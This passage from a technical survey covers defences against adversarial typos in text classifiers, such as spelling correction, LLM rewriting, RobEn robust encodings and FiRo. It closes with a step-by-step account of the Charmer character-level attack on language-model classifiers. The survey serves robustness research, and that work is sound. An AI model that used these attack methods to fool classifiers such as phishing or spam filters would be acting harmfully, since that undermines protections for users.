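Jayanthi and colleagues also repeated the 2019 attacks on film-review classifiers. They added context information to the semi-character network from ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. The corrector left unknown words as typed. With it, the word-level classifier scored 64.0% after one edit and 58.0% after two, slightly better than the 63.2% and 54.0% with the neutral word in 2019. The character-level classifier did worse, scoring 51.5% and 41.0%, compared with 55.2% and 48.4% with the neutral word. Better use of context did not make up for passing unknown typos to a classifier that reads every letter. They did not run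 this test on a BERT classifier.

*BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) describes a program that combines spelling with context. The program first uses edit distance to give each dictionary entry a probability of being the intended word. In the misspelt sentence "A man ix riding ;n s voat", "voat" is one edit away from "boat", "coat" and "goat". The program then hides each position in turn, uses BERT to estimate which words would fit there, and multiplies the two sets of probabilities. It repeats this across the sentence, so that a better guess at one word improves the context for the next. Finally, it uses another language model, GPT, to choose between different ways of dividing the text into words.

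The program restored this example as "a man is riding in a boat", which is correct except that the original had "on" instead of "in". The 2019 recogniser produced "a man imax riding on s voat". "Imax" probably comes from its training on film reviews.

Keller and colleagues tested ten kinds of damage, including missing spaces, phonetic spellings and look-alike characters, and scored how close each restored sentence was in meaning to the original. When the letters inside words were out of order, the 2019 recogniser scored 0.520 and the new program 0.539. On keyboard typos, they scored 0.416 and 0.832. The comparison puts the 2019 recogniser at a disadvantage, because it relies on the first and last letters being correct and was not trained on most of these kinds of damage. The results still show how much its protection depended on the rules the attack followed.

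Keller and colleagues did not measure classification accuracy, so their results do not show whether restoring sentences protects a classifier. When their program fails, it tends to produce a sensible sentence with a different meaning. For example, it turned a badly damaged headline about China giving US regulators access to something into "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over". A classifier cannot detect that such a sentence is wrong. The program also took eight seconds per sentence, compared with 0.1 for the older recogniser.

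*MaskPure* (2024) describes a defence that hides words, has a language model fill the gaps, and chooses the label by a vote, without trying to identify the typos. Against some particularly difficult attacks, its accuracy was up to 25% higher than that of earlier defences. Some of that gain may come from randomness hindering the attacker's search rather than from greater robustness.

Most of this work is on English, and edit distance works poorly for some writing systems. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Korean typists enter separate letters, called jamo, which the computer combines into syllable blocks. One wrong keystroke can produce a different valid syllable or leave a letter uncombined. A corrector that counts edits between whole blocks ignores the letters within them.

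### What correction removes from ordinary text

Sperduti and Moreo note that correcting spelling before classifying is common in industry, but they doubt it can solve the problem. There is often no single correct form to restore, as with "labor" and "labour". Misspellings can also be informative. Someone who types "allñow" for "allow" was probably using a Spanish keyboard, where "ñ" is next to "l", and an authorship identification program could use this clue.

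Misspellings could be a useful clue for phishing filters, because bad spelling was long a sign of a fraudulent email. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) trained fifteen detectors on email that had undergone basic cleaning. They then trained the same fifteen on email in which a program had also corrected the spelling and separated run-together words. They tested both sets of detectors on email from later years than the training data.

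Kulal and colleagues' figures for the later email are mixed, although they conclude that the additional processing consistently helped. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of phishing emails a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Correction and word splitting raised this score for nine detectors and lowered it for six. The best detector's score fell from 86.6% to 84.4%. None of these emails had been altered to fool the detectors, so the figures measure only the effect on ordinary text. A developer would have to weigh a drop of this size against the protection gained under attack.

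### Language models as correctors

A developer can ask a large language model to repair the input, since it can correct text without special training. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) gives a prompt for this, with examples of reordered letters and look-alike characters for the model to imitate.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured how much correcting the spelling helps. They put a random typo into 10% of the words in yes-or-no questions about a passage, which are close to a classification task, and in school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, answered 83% of the yes-or-no questions correctly without typos and 73% with them.

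The table shows the share of the lost accuracy that each kind of correction recovered. A score of 100% means accuracy returned to its level on clean text, and a negative score means the correction lowered accuracy further.

| Corrector | Yes or no, keyboard slips | Yes or no, swaps | Mathematics, keyboard slips | Mathematics, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | 30% | −10% | 13% | −29% |
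| The answering model itself | −600% | −620% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 114% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The spelling checker's 30% is a gain of three questions in a hundred, and its −10% is a loss of one. In the second row, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions with keyboard slips fell from 73% to 13% when the model rewrote the text before answering, a drop far too large to be chance. Zhu and colleagues explain that the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Guessing would have scored around 50%, so many of the replies were probably not usable answers.

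The larger model did not cause this kind of damage. It completely repaired the keyboard slips in the yes-or-no questions but recovered nothing in the other three tests. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a more capable rewriter does not solve the problem. This goes further than their evidence, since Llama-3.3-70B is well behind the strongest models of 2026.

They also built a corrector that replaces suspicious words with close matches from the vocabulary. It restored the original word 67 to 70% of the time, but it did not significantly raise accuracy in any of eight tests and lowered it in one. Their explanation, which recalls the background model of 2019, is that a fluent wrong word changes the meaning without any sign of an error, whereas an odd fragment at least shows that something is wrong.

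All the typos in this study were random. An attacker could look for typos that the corrector turns into the wrong word, which could lower accuracy further. Some typos, such as "21" for "12", also cannot be corrected with a dictionary, because both are valid numbers.

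## Robust encodings: giving similar words the same code

A spelling corrector has to choose which word the writer meant, and a wrong choice can mislead the classifier more than the typo would have. Jones and colleagues avoid this choice with RobEn (short for "robust encodings"), which sorts similar-looking words into groups and passes the classifier only the group each word belongs to. If "taught", "thought" and the typo "thaught" are in one group, an attacker who swaps one for another doesn't change the classifier's input.

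RobEn splits a classifier f into two parts:

$$f(x)=g(\alpha(x))$$

The encoding function α is a fixed lookup procedure that turns a sentence x into a sequence of codes, one per word. The classifier g then maps the codes to a label. To train g, a developer encodes the training sentences and trains on the codes and original labels in the ordinary way, without adding typos. g can be any kind of network, and Jones and colleagues used BERT.

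A good α needs both stability and fidelity, which conflict. Stability means that typos don't change the code. Fidelity means that different words keep different codes, because g can't distinguish words that share one. Giving every sentence the same code would be perfectly stable but useless. Fidelity would be perfect if the encoding left every sentence as typed, but this would offer no protection. Stability is closely related to the sensitivity that Pruthi and colleagues measured, since both depend on how many different inputs an attacker can get through to the classifier.

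### How many typos the encoding has to absorb

Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit in every word, but not change the first or last letter. The number of forms a word can take under this rule depends on its length, n. The table gives the general count for words of three letters or more, with three examples.

| Edit | n letters | "the" | "movie" | "miserable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
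| Insert a letter | 25n − 24 | 51 | 101 | 201 |
| Delete a letter | n − 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Replace a letter | 25(n − 2) | 25 | 75 | 175 |
| Swap two neighbours | n − 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Leave the word alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 52n − 78 | 78 | 182 | 390 |

The insertion count is 26 letters for each of the n − 1 gaps, minus one duplicate for each of the n − 2 inner letters. The other rows are calculated from the n − 2 inner letters and the n − 3 adjacent pairs among them.

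With 78 forms for "was" as well, the product 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 gives the 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable". (The formula slightly overcounts words with a double letter inside. "Feel" has 128 forms, not 130, because deleting either "e" gives "fel" and swapping them changes nothing.)

### From a word to its code

The encoding starts from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. Jones and colleagues took the most frequent words in the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts, and kept only those that also appear in GloVe, a published set of word vectors. They then sorted these words into groups. Given a finished grouping, α handles each string in a sentence on its own:

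1. If the string is a listed word, it gets the code of that word's group.
2. If it is not listed but is an allowed typo of one or more listed words, it gets the code of the most frequent of those words.
3. If it is neither, it becomes BERT's mask symbol, the placeholder that stands for a hidden word in BERT's original training.

The code for a group is its most frequent member. In his doctoral thesis, *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (2020), Jia, one of the inventors of RobEn, points out that a network trained from scratch could use arbitrary symbols instead. BERT, however, was pretrained on real words, and it can benefit from that pretraining only if the codes are real words too.

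The second rule favours the most frequent word because this leaves fewer words in a text open to attack. In a language with only three words, each with its own code, "at" might make up 60% of all text, "about" 30% and "abet" 10%. The string "aet" could be "at" with an added "e" or "abet" without its "b". If "aet" gets the code for "abet", an attacker can use it to change the code of "at", which affects 60% of the words in a text. If "aet" gets the code for "at", the attacker can use it to change only the code of "abet", which affects 10%.

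This rule can't help when a typo spells another word in the vocabulary. If an attacker turns "salt" into "slat", the first rule applies and "slat" gets its own group's code. The change has no effect only if both words are in the same group. Most of the protection therefore depends on how the words are grouped, and Jones and colleagues tried two ways of grouping them.

### Connected components: grouping for stability alone

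The simpler method links any two listed words that share a typo. A word counts among its own allowed forms, so this also links words one edit apart, such as "salt" and "slat". The method then puts all words joined by a chain of links into one group, known in graph theory as a connected component.

The chains can join words that look quite different. Jia's thesis illustrates this with five words:

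| Linked words | Typo they share |
|---|---|
| at, aunt | aut |
| at, abet | aet |
| aunt, abet | auet |
| abet, about | abot |
| about, abrupt | aboupt |

"At" and "abrupt" have no typo in common, but a chain connects them through "abet" and "about", so all of these words get the same code. The attacker can't change a word's first or last letter, so every word in a group must have the same first letter and the same last letter, which means "at" and "an" can't be in the same group.

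Jones and colleagues measure stability by counting the codes an attacker can reach from each word. Let B(w) be the set of allowed forms of a word w, including w itself, and let π be the rule that turns a single string into its code. The set of reachable codes is

$$B_\pi(w)=\{\pi(\tilde w):\tilde w\in B(w)\}$$

and the stability of a grouping C is

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|$$

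Here N is the number of listed words, ρ(w) is the word w's share of running text, and the vertical bars give the number of codes in the set. Without its minus sign, the sum is the average number of codes an attacker can choose from when attacking a word picked at random from a text. The best possible value of Stab is −1, which means that no attack can change any listed word's code.

Connected components reach a stability of −1. They are also the finest grouping that does, because if two words share a typo but have different codes, the typo's code must differ from at least one of theirs. Any other grouping with a stability of −1 would have to merge whole components, which loses more information without improving stability.

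The guarantee covers only listed words. In the three-word language, the unlisted word "ablest" is two edits away from "abet" and further from the others, so it becomes the mask symbol. If an attacker deletes the "l", the result is "abest", which is "abet" with an added "s", so it gets the code for "abet". The attacker has changed the input to g with one typo. Jia gives this as the reason connected components still leave a small gap between standard and robust accuracy.

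### Agglomerative clusters: giving up some stability for fidelity

In the group of five, the common words "at" and "about" share a code only because the rare word "abet" lies between them. A better compromise would group "at" with "aunt" and "about" with "abrupt". Only "abet" would then have typos that lead to both groups, and few sentences contain that word.

To find such compromises automatically, Jones and colleagues needed a measure of fidelity to weigh against stability. They based it on how a shared code affects training. If "at" and "abet" have the same code, most of the training examples with that code contain "at", so g learns to treat the code as "at". It then handles sentences with "at" almost as well as before, but does worse on sentences with "abet". Merging a common word with a rare one should therefore reduce fidelity only a little, much less than merging two common words would.

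They represent word i as a vector v<sub>i</sub> with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The vector for a group is the average of its members' vectors, weighted by frequency:

$$\mu_j=\frac{\sum_{w_i\in C_j}\rho(w_i)\,v_i}{\sum_{w_i\in C_j}\rho(w_i)}$$

Fidelity is minus the average squared distance between a word's own vector and the vector of its group, where c(i) is the group that contains word i:

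$$\mathrm{Fid}(C)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

If every word has its own group, every distance is zero and Fid is 0, its highest value. The final score combines the two measures, with a weight γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much fidelity counts:

$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C)$$

Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3. The words of the three-word language can be grouped in five ways, and the table shows the score of each grouping at this setting.

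| Groups | Codes reachable from "at", "about", "abet" | Stab | Fid | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {at, about, abet} | 1, 1, 1 | −1.0 | −0.54 | −0.862 |
| {at, abet}, {about} | 1, 1, 2 | −1.1 | −0.171 | −0.821 |
| {at}, {about, abet} | 1, 1, 2 | −1.1 | −0.15 | −0.815 |
| {at, about}, {abet} | 1, 1, 2 | −1.1 | −0.40 | −0.89 |
| {at}, {about}, {abet} | 1, 1, 3 | −1.2 | 0 | −0.84 |

The stability figures come from the second column. "At" and "about" always keep their codes, because any typo they share with "abet" gets their code. When all three words are separate, an attacker can leave "abet" unchanged, change it to "aet" to get the code for "at", or change it to "abot" to get the code for "about". "Abet" has a frequency of 0.1 and can therefore get three codes, so Stab is −(0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = −1.2. Grouping "abet" with either neighbour removes one of the three codes and raises Stab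 to −1.1. Grouping all three words removes another and raises it to −1.0.

We first calculate fidelity for the single group, whose average vector is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The vector for "at" is (1, 0, 0), so its squared distance from the average is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.86 for "about" and 1.26 for "abet". The average of these squared distances, weighted by word frequency, is 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 1.26 = 0.54, so Fid is −0.54.

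Fid is minus the probability of guessing a word wrongly from its code alone, averaged over running text. The guess is drawn from the group of words that share the code, in proportion to their frequency. For the group here, the guess is right with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 and wrong with probability 0.54.

For example, in the grouping {at, abet}, {about}, 70% of words have the code that "at" and "abet" share. Six in seven of these are "at" and one in seven is "abet", so a guess is wrong with probability 2 × 6/7 × 1/7, or about 0.245. The remaining 30% are "about", for which the guess is always right. Fid is therefore −0.7 × 0.245, or about −0.171. If "abet" joins "about" instead, guesses at the shared code are wrong more often, with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.375, but only 40% of words have that code, so Fid is −0.4 × 0.375 = −0.15.

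The last column combines the two measures. For example, the best grouping scores 0.3 × (−0.15) + 0.7 × (−1.1) = −0.815. Both groupings that pair "abet" with a word it shares typos with score better than the two extremes, and pairing it with "about" is slightly better than pairing it with "at". The grouping {at, about}, {abet} has the worst score because it merges the two common words but is no more stable than the other pairings.

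#### How the program searches

With 100,000 words there are far too many possible groupings to score, so Jones and colleagues used a standard technique called agglomerative clustering. The program starts with every word in its own group. Among all pairs of groups with at least one link between them, it merges the pair that improves Φ most, and it repeats this until no merge would improve Φ. In the three-word language, the program starts with a score of −0.84. Merging "at" with "abet" would raise the score to −0.821, and merging "about" with "abet" would raise it to −0.815, so the program merges "about" with "abet". Adding "at" to that group would lower the score to −0.862, so the program stops.

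The program never undoes a merge, so it finds a good grouping but not necessarily the best one. It merges only linked groups, so merges in one connected component don't affect the others. The code that Jones and colleagues released therefore starts from the connected components and divides the work between two parallel jobs.

The published description contains a slip that matters to anyone rebuilding the method. Both the paper and Jia's thesis state that the program approximately minimises Φ, and the step-by-step algorithm in both accepts a merge only if it lowers Φ. But the formulas define Φ so that higher is better, so the program has to maximise it. Followed literally, the algorithm would make no merges in the three-word language, because both possible first merges raise Φ. Elsewhere, both texts correctly describe choosing the merge that increases Φ most. The slip probably arose because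 minimising would be right if Stab and Fid had no minus signs.

#### What the weight does

In the three-word language, the best grouping changes twice as γ rises. Below roughly 0.20, stability dominates and all three words share a code, as they would with connected components. Between 0.20 and 0.40, "about" and "abet" share a code and "at" has its own. Above 0.40, fidelity dominates and each word has its own code.

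Setting γ to 0.3 still strongly favours merging. If two words are linked only to each other and the rarer one has frequency b, merging them improves stability by at least b, because the rarer word loses its second code. It reduces fidelity by less than 2b, however common the other word is. With γ at 0.3, merging therefore adds at least 0.7b to Φ through stability and subtracts less than 0.6b through fidelity, so the program always merges such a pair. It gives linked words separate codes only in components of three or more words, where a rare word such as "abet" may connect common ones.

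### Testing every typo without trying every typo

For most classifiers, computing robust accuracy on this attack surface is infeasible because it requires running the classifier on every version of a sentence, and even a four-word sentence can have hundreds of millions. RobEn makes the computation possible because g takes only the codes as input. Versions with the same codes therefore get the same label, so testing each distinct sequence of codes once is enough.

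Finding those sequences is also quick, because α treats every word separately. For "the movie was miserable", a program looks up the codes for the 78 forms of "the", then for the 182 forms of "movie", and so on. That takes 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 lookups, because the numbers of forms add up instead of multiplying. The possible code sequences for the whole sentence are then all the combinations of the codes found for its words, and their number is

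$$|B_\alpha(x)|=\prod_{i=1}^{L}|B_\pi(x_i)|$$

where L is the number of words. Suppose the lookups find two codes each for "movie" and "miserable" and one each for "the" and "was". There are then 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 sequences, and four runs of g settle the matter for all 431,842,320 versions. If g gives the right label all four times, no typo in the attack surface can fool the system on this sentence. If it fails once, some typo can.

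This procedure gives the exact robust accuracy, whereas a search-based attack gives only an upper bound. A better search could not lower the figure for the tested sentences, as long as the attacker makes only the permitted changes.

The number of sequences still multiplies with each word, so the procedure is practical only if the encoding is stable. Fourteen words with two codes each give 16,384 sequences. Jones and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 and counted any sentence above it as a success for the attacker, which can only make the reported robust accuracy too low. Just 0.009% of their test sentences exceeded the limit.

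The same procedure works when the attacker may alter only a limited number of words. The program then tests only the code sequences that differ from the original in at most that many places.

If a spelling corrector reads the whole sentence, a program can't work out its possible outputs one word at a time, because the output for "movie" may depend on how the attacker has misspelt "miserable". Jones and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, a corrector that always restored the right word would be just as stable as their encoding and have higher fidelity. But real correctors make mistakes, and finding out which typos cause them would require trying every version of the sentence.

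Jia attributes the guarantee to the codes being discrete. Two codes are either identical or different, and any classifier gives the same answer for identical codes. He contrasts this with 2018 work by Garg and colleagues, who looked for numerical features that change only slightly when the input changes slightly. A classifier that is very sensitive to those features can still change its answer, so a guarantee would also have to cover the classifier.

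That is also why RobEn works with BERT. Other ways of proving robustness, such as computing bounds on every number inside a network, depend on the network's architecture, and the bounds tend to loosen as networks get deeper. In the talk abstract *Building Adversarially Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, Jia describes the strengths of the two approaches as complementary. Proofs about the network handle long inputs well, while encodings work with any network and can serve many tasks at once.

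### One encoding for many tasks

To build α, a developer needs a word list, the frequency of each word and the set of allowed typos. None of these involves labels, so the same α can serve a spam filter and a film-review classifier. Jones and colleagues used the same encoding for six tasks, including judging film reviews, spotting duplicate questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They still had to train a separate g for each task, but they could do so with ordinary training. By contrast, a developer who trains a network to be provably robust has to repeat that training for every new task or network.

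A shared encoding can't be ideal for every task, because different tasks need different information. Jones and colleagues give the example of a code shared by the numbers 2 and 6. A program can still use it to tell odd numbers from even ones, but can't give the correct remainder after division by 3 for both numbers, because the remainders are 2 and 0. Jia points out that two sentences with the same meaning can share a code in most tasks, but not when the task is to identify the author, since the choice of words may be the best clue.

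The formula for Fid therefore cautiously counts any merger of different words as a loss, whatever they mean. It penalises merging "labor" with "labour" as heavily as merging two unrelated words of the same frequencies. For a film-review classifier, though, merging "best" with "bust" would do real damage, while merging the two spellings of "labour" would do almost none. Jones and colleagues note that they could have represented words by vectors that reflect meaning, which would reduce the penalty for merging similar words, but they chose not to so as to avoid further assumptions about the tasks.

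One part of the encoding, the value of γ, does depend on a task. Jones and colleagues chose 0.3 because it gave the highest robust accuracy on a set of film reviews set aside for tuning, and then used it for the other five tasks. A developer whose task depends more on exact wording might do better with a higher value.

The encoding also depends on which typos attackers are allowed to make. If they could change first letters too, "at" could become "it", and words that previously had no typos in common would need to be linked. The developer would then have to rebuild the groups and retrain every classifier g.

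### What the encoding loses by ignoring context

Because α encodes one word at a time, it gives the string "thaught" the same code whether the writer meant "taught" or "thought". More seriously, information is also lost from text without typos. "Taught" and "thought" share the typo "thaught", so connected components give them the same code even when both are spelt correctly. A corrector can leave a correctly spelt sentence unchanged, but RobEn encodes every sentence, whether or not it has been attacked.

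*FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) gives an example of how encoding can distort an ordinary sentence. In the original, Alex Trebek, host of the quiz show Jeopardy!, was recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles. The encoded version began "alex think, heart of jeopardy!" and ended with "a mother heart attack in less angeles". Each of the four replacements has the same first and last letters as the original word, as the linking rule requires. "Host" and "heart" now have the same code, so g can distinguish the host from the organ only by the surrounding words.

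BERT, which serves as g, can infer some of the original words from context. Jia points out that g uses context heavily, although α uses none, so in principle it could work much as a spelling corrector does. Because BERT is trained on encoded sentences, it can also learn that "heart of" followed by the name of a programme often refers to a presenter. But the surrounding words have been encoded too, so some of the clues may be lost. Context also cannot help when a sentence makes sense with either word, as in "She taught about it" and "She thought about it".

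Losing the distinction between similar words matters less when classifying film reviews than when comparing two sentences, where a single word may decide the answer. Names are especially likely to be confused with other words, because many names are rare and so are given the code of a more common word.

Nguyen and Chen tried to keep more of the original text by reintroducing context. Their program, FiRo, also starts from spelling. For each input word, it lists the vocabulary words one edit away, usually fewer than a hundred, and chooses one using the input word and its immediate neighbours. They limited the context to these neighbours so that a typo in one place could not affect the whole sentence.

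FiRo scored 0.91 and RobEn 0.68 on a measure of how many words in the output match the clean original. The measure is somewhat unfair to RobEn because it counts every replaced word as an error. A classifier trained on the codes loses information only where words share a code, and losing a rare word may affect it very little.

Even this small amount of context makes an exact check much harder. FiRo's output for "movie" in "the movie was miserable" can also depend on the typos in "the" and "was", so a program would have to try 78 × 182 × 78 = 1,107,288 combinations to find every possible output for that one word. With RobEn, 182 lookups are enough. Nguyen and Chen tested FiRo by searching for damaging typos, so the accuracy they report under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. Jones and colleagues saw no fundamental conflict between context and robust encodings, but they left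 it to future work to make a context-dependent encoding stable.

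## How well robust encodings worked, and which attacks they did not cover

Jones and colleagues tested RobEn on six tasks from GLUE, a public collection of English comprehension tests. In SST-2, a classifier decides whether a film review is positive or negative. In MRPC, it decides whether two sentences from online news mean the same thing, and in QQP, whether two questions from the website Quora do. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In MNLI and RTE, which are entailment tasks, it decides whether one passage follows from another.

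Jones and colleagues used BERT as the classifier in every system. They compared RobEn with BERT alone, with BERT trained on four extra misspelt copies of each example, and with BERT behind the neutral-word version of Pruthi's corrector, which they retrained for each task. As before, the attacker could put one typo inside every word. Against the other three systems, a program searched for harmful typos one word at a time and kept the five most damaging versions of the sentence at each step. For RobEn, the program tested every reachable code sequence, so its figures are exact.

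The table gives the results for RobEn with agglomerative clusters.

| Task | BERT, clean | BERT, attacked | Corrector, clean | Corrector, attacked | RobEn, clean | RobEn, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8% | 8.7% | 89.6% | 53.2% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| MRPC | 87.7% | 10.0% | 80.9% | 30.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| QQP | 91.3% | 17.4% | 87.6% | 52.0% | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| MNLI | 84.6% | 0.7% | 75.9% | 23.0% | 69.1% | 62.8% |
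| QNLI | 88.6% | 0.7% | 80.5% | 32.3% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| RTE | 71.1% | 1.8% | 54.9% | 21.3% | 59.2% | 49.8% |
| Average | 86.2% | 6.6% | 78.2% | 35.3% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

Training on misspelt copies helped little. Accuracy averaged 83.1% on clean text and 12.2% under attack, and on MRPC the training made BERT easier to fool.

RobEn's average robust accuracy is 36 points above the corrector's accuracy under attack, and the true gap is probably wider. The corrector's 35.3% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because the search tried only a few typos of each word. Against the same search, RobEn scored 73.4%, 38 points higher. Testing every typo lowered RobEn's score by 2.1 points, but it would probably lower the corrector's much more, because the corrector's output can vary in many more ways.

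RobEn also scored higher than earlier defences did against weaker attackers. Pruthi and colleagues' best system scored 75.0% on film reviews after a single typo, while RobEn scored 80.7% with a typo allowed in every word. Jones and colleagues also cite a network that Huang and colleagues trained in 2019 to withstand three letter substitutions. Its guaranteed accuracy on film reviews was 74.9%.

### The cost on ordinary text

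RobEn lowered BERT's average accuracy on clean text by 10.1 points. The loss was largest on MNLI, at 15.5 points, and smallest on the two tasks that test whether sentences have the same meaning, MRPC (3.9) and QQP (6.3). These smaller losses are surprising because such comparisons seem to depend more on exact wording than judging a film review, where the loss was 10.7 points. One likely reason is that RobEn encodes both sentences in the same way, so if "host" becomes "heart" in both, they still match.

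The corrector also lowered scores on clean text. It scored only 2.1 points more than RobEn there on average, and it scored less than RobEn on MRPC and RTE.

RobEn is less accurate than plain BERT on unaltered text but more accurate on attacked text, so the better choice depends on how much of the text is under attack. If attackers tamper with a share p of the texts, plain BERT's expected accuracy is 86.2 − 79.6p and RobEn's is 76.1 − 4.8p. The two are equal when p is about 13.5%. This calculation assumes that every attacker searches as hard as the 2020 program did. In a spam filter that faces mostly careless misspellings, the share of altered messages would have to be higher before RobEn became the more accurate choice.

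RobEn's weakest result is on RTE, which has 277 test examples and two possible answers. Its robust accuracy there is 49.8%, or 138 correct. A program that always gave the more common answer would get at least 139 right (50.2%), and typos could not affect it. RobEn under attack is therefore no better than a constant answer on this task. Jones and colleagues excluded WNLI, another GLUE task, from their tests partly because most systems submitted for it could not beat a constant answer.

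On the other tasks, RobEn scores higher than always giving the most common label would. That strategy scores at least a third on MNLI, which has three labels, and at least half on the two-label tasks. It scores more where one label is especially common, so RobEn's lead on some tasks may be smaller than these minimums suggest. Under attack, the corrector scored below even the minimum on MRPC, MNLI, QNLI and RTE.

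The entailment scores may also be unfairly low, because some of the allowed edits change the right answer. Nguyen and Chen give the example "Tom testified against John. Tom refused to turn on his friend." The second sentence contradicts the first. Changing the second "Tom" to "Tim" removes the contradiction, so a careful reader would change the label. But "Tim" differs from "Tom" by only one inner letter, so Jones's attack surface includes this edit, and the score counts the new label as a mistake.

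### How little typos change after encoding

With agglomerative clusters, 66% of the film reviews have only one reachable code sequence, so an attacker can misspell every word in such a review without changing BERT's input. The share of such inputs is 25% for RTE and averages 46% across the six tasks.

Connected components raise the average to 62%, and only unlisted words such as "ablest" keep it below 100%.

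With agglomerative clusters, more than half of the texts have at least two reachable sequences, but robust accuracy is only 4.8 points below standard accuracy. BERT usually gives all of a text's reachable sequences the same label.

Jones and colleagues also limited how many words the attacker could alter. In every task, an attacker limited to four words could do as much damage to RobEn as one who could alter them all. Most words in a sentence have only one reachable code, so typos in them have no effect, and the attacker soon runs out of useful words to misspell. With RobEn, the attacker therefore gains very little from the enormous number of allowed versions of a sentence.

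The weight γ trades stability for fidelity. On film reviews, standard and robust accuracy were almost equal at γ = 0 (connected components). As expected, standard accuracy rose and the gap between the two widened as Jones and colleagues raised γ, so robust accuracy rose at first and then fell. Across the six tasks, the more complicated agglomerative clusters beat connected components by 3.4 points in standard accuracy but only 1.3 points in robust accuracy.

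### A larger attack surface at a lower cost

Jones and colleagues built a second version of RobEn for attackers who can put a word's inner letters in any order. "Miserable" has 5,040 such arrangements, including "mlbareise", which few people could read. A search that tried five random arrangements per word cut plain BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. RobEn with connected components had 81.4% accuracy on clean text and the same robust accuracy.

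The two figures are equal because scrambling never changes a code. The code for a group can consist of the first letter, the inner letters in alphabetical order, and the last letter. "Salt" and "slat" both become s-al-t. Every string has such a code, so the method also protects unlisted words.

Scrambling also avoids the long chains that put "at" and "abrupt" in the same group. Scrambling a scrambled word gives another scramble of the original, so all the words in a group have exactly the same letters. With one-letter edits, each link in a chain can bring in a different letter.

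Because scrambling merges so few words, defending against it lowered accuracy on clean text by an average of only 4.8 points, less than half the loss from defending against one-letter edits. On film reviews the loss was 0.6 points. The accuracy lost to a robust encoding thus depends less on how many forms each word can take than on how many real words have forms in common.

### Encodings that keep more of the text

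Nguyen and Chen compared RobEn with FiRo, their program that also uses neighbouring words, on the same six tasks. They let the attacker alter between zero and seven words.

The first test gave each defended system texts with typos that had fooled plain BERT, and FiRo was more accurate than RobEn. In the second test, the search for typos queried the defended systems directly. When BERT had been trained on each program's output, FiRo was more accurate if the attacker altered at most three words, and RobEn was more accurate if the attacker altered more.

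This fits the finding that RobEn's accuracy stops falling after four words are altered. FiRo starts with higher accuracy because it preserves more of the text, but its accuracy apparently keeps falling beyond that point.

FiRo was slightly more stable than RobEn under random typos, although RobEn held up better against an attacker who altered many words. Nguyen and Chen made ten increasingly misspelt copies of each text and counted how many different outputs each program produced. On their scale, where 1 means all outputs were identical, FiRo scored 0.962 and RobEn 0.931.

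Nguyen and Chen also tested FiRo and RobEn on finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text. RobEn did poorly because it often replaces names with more common words. FiRo did better at every level of attack, although this test used only typos chosen to fool plain BERT. FiRo is also more practical because a developer can place it in front of an existing classifier, whereas RobEn requires a classifier trained on its codes.

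Other researchers have built encodings that tolerate typos without sorting words into fixed groups. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2021 method by Sankar and colleagues that computes a short binary code for each word, partly from the letter sequences it contains. A misspelling keeps many of those sequences, so its code tends to be similar to the original's. Computing the codes saves memory, because the program doesn't need to store a vector for every word. But the misspelling's code can still differ from the original's, so the method doesn't allow the quick, exact check that RobEn does.

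### Charmer: an attack that can edit anything

Jones's attackers made only the kinds of typo that RobEn was designed to absorb. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, removed that restriction. Their program, Charmer, needs only the classifier's scores and changes one character at a time:

1. It lists every position where an edit is possible. These are the characters themselves and the gaps before, between and after them. "Dull" has four characters and five gaps, so it has nine positions. Filling a gap inserts a character, and emptying a character's position deletes it.
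2. It puts a space in each position in turn, as a test character, and records how far the classifier's scores move from the correct label towards a wrong one. If the position already holds a space, it deletes the space instead.
3. It takes the twenty positions with the largest effect and tries every available character in each of them, as well as a deletion.
4. It keeps the single most damaging change. If the label is still correct, it returns to step 2 with the altered text, up to a limit of ten changes in most of the tests.

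The test character greatly reduces the number of times the attack has to run the classifier. A film review has about 214 positions on average, and the reviews contain 55 different characters. Trying every character and a deletion at every position would take 214 × 56 = 11,984 runs for each change. Charmer uses 214 runs to score the positions and 20 × 56 = 1,120 to test the 20 best, or 1,334 in all.

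DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words once, but Charmer rescores the positions after each change. This helps with a text such as "an awful, terrible film". Once Charmer has misspelt "awful", the label depends much more on "terrible", and the next scores reflect that.

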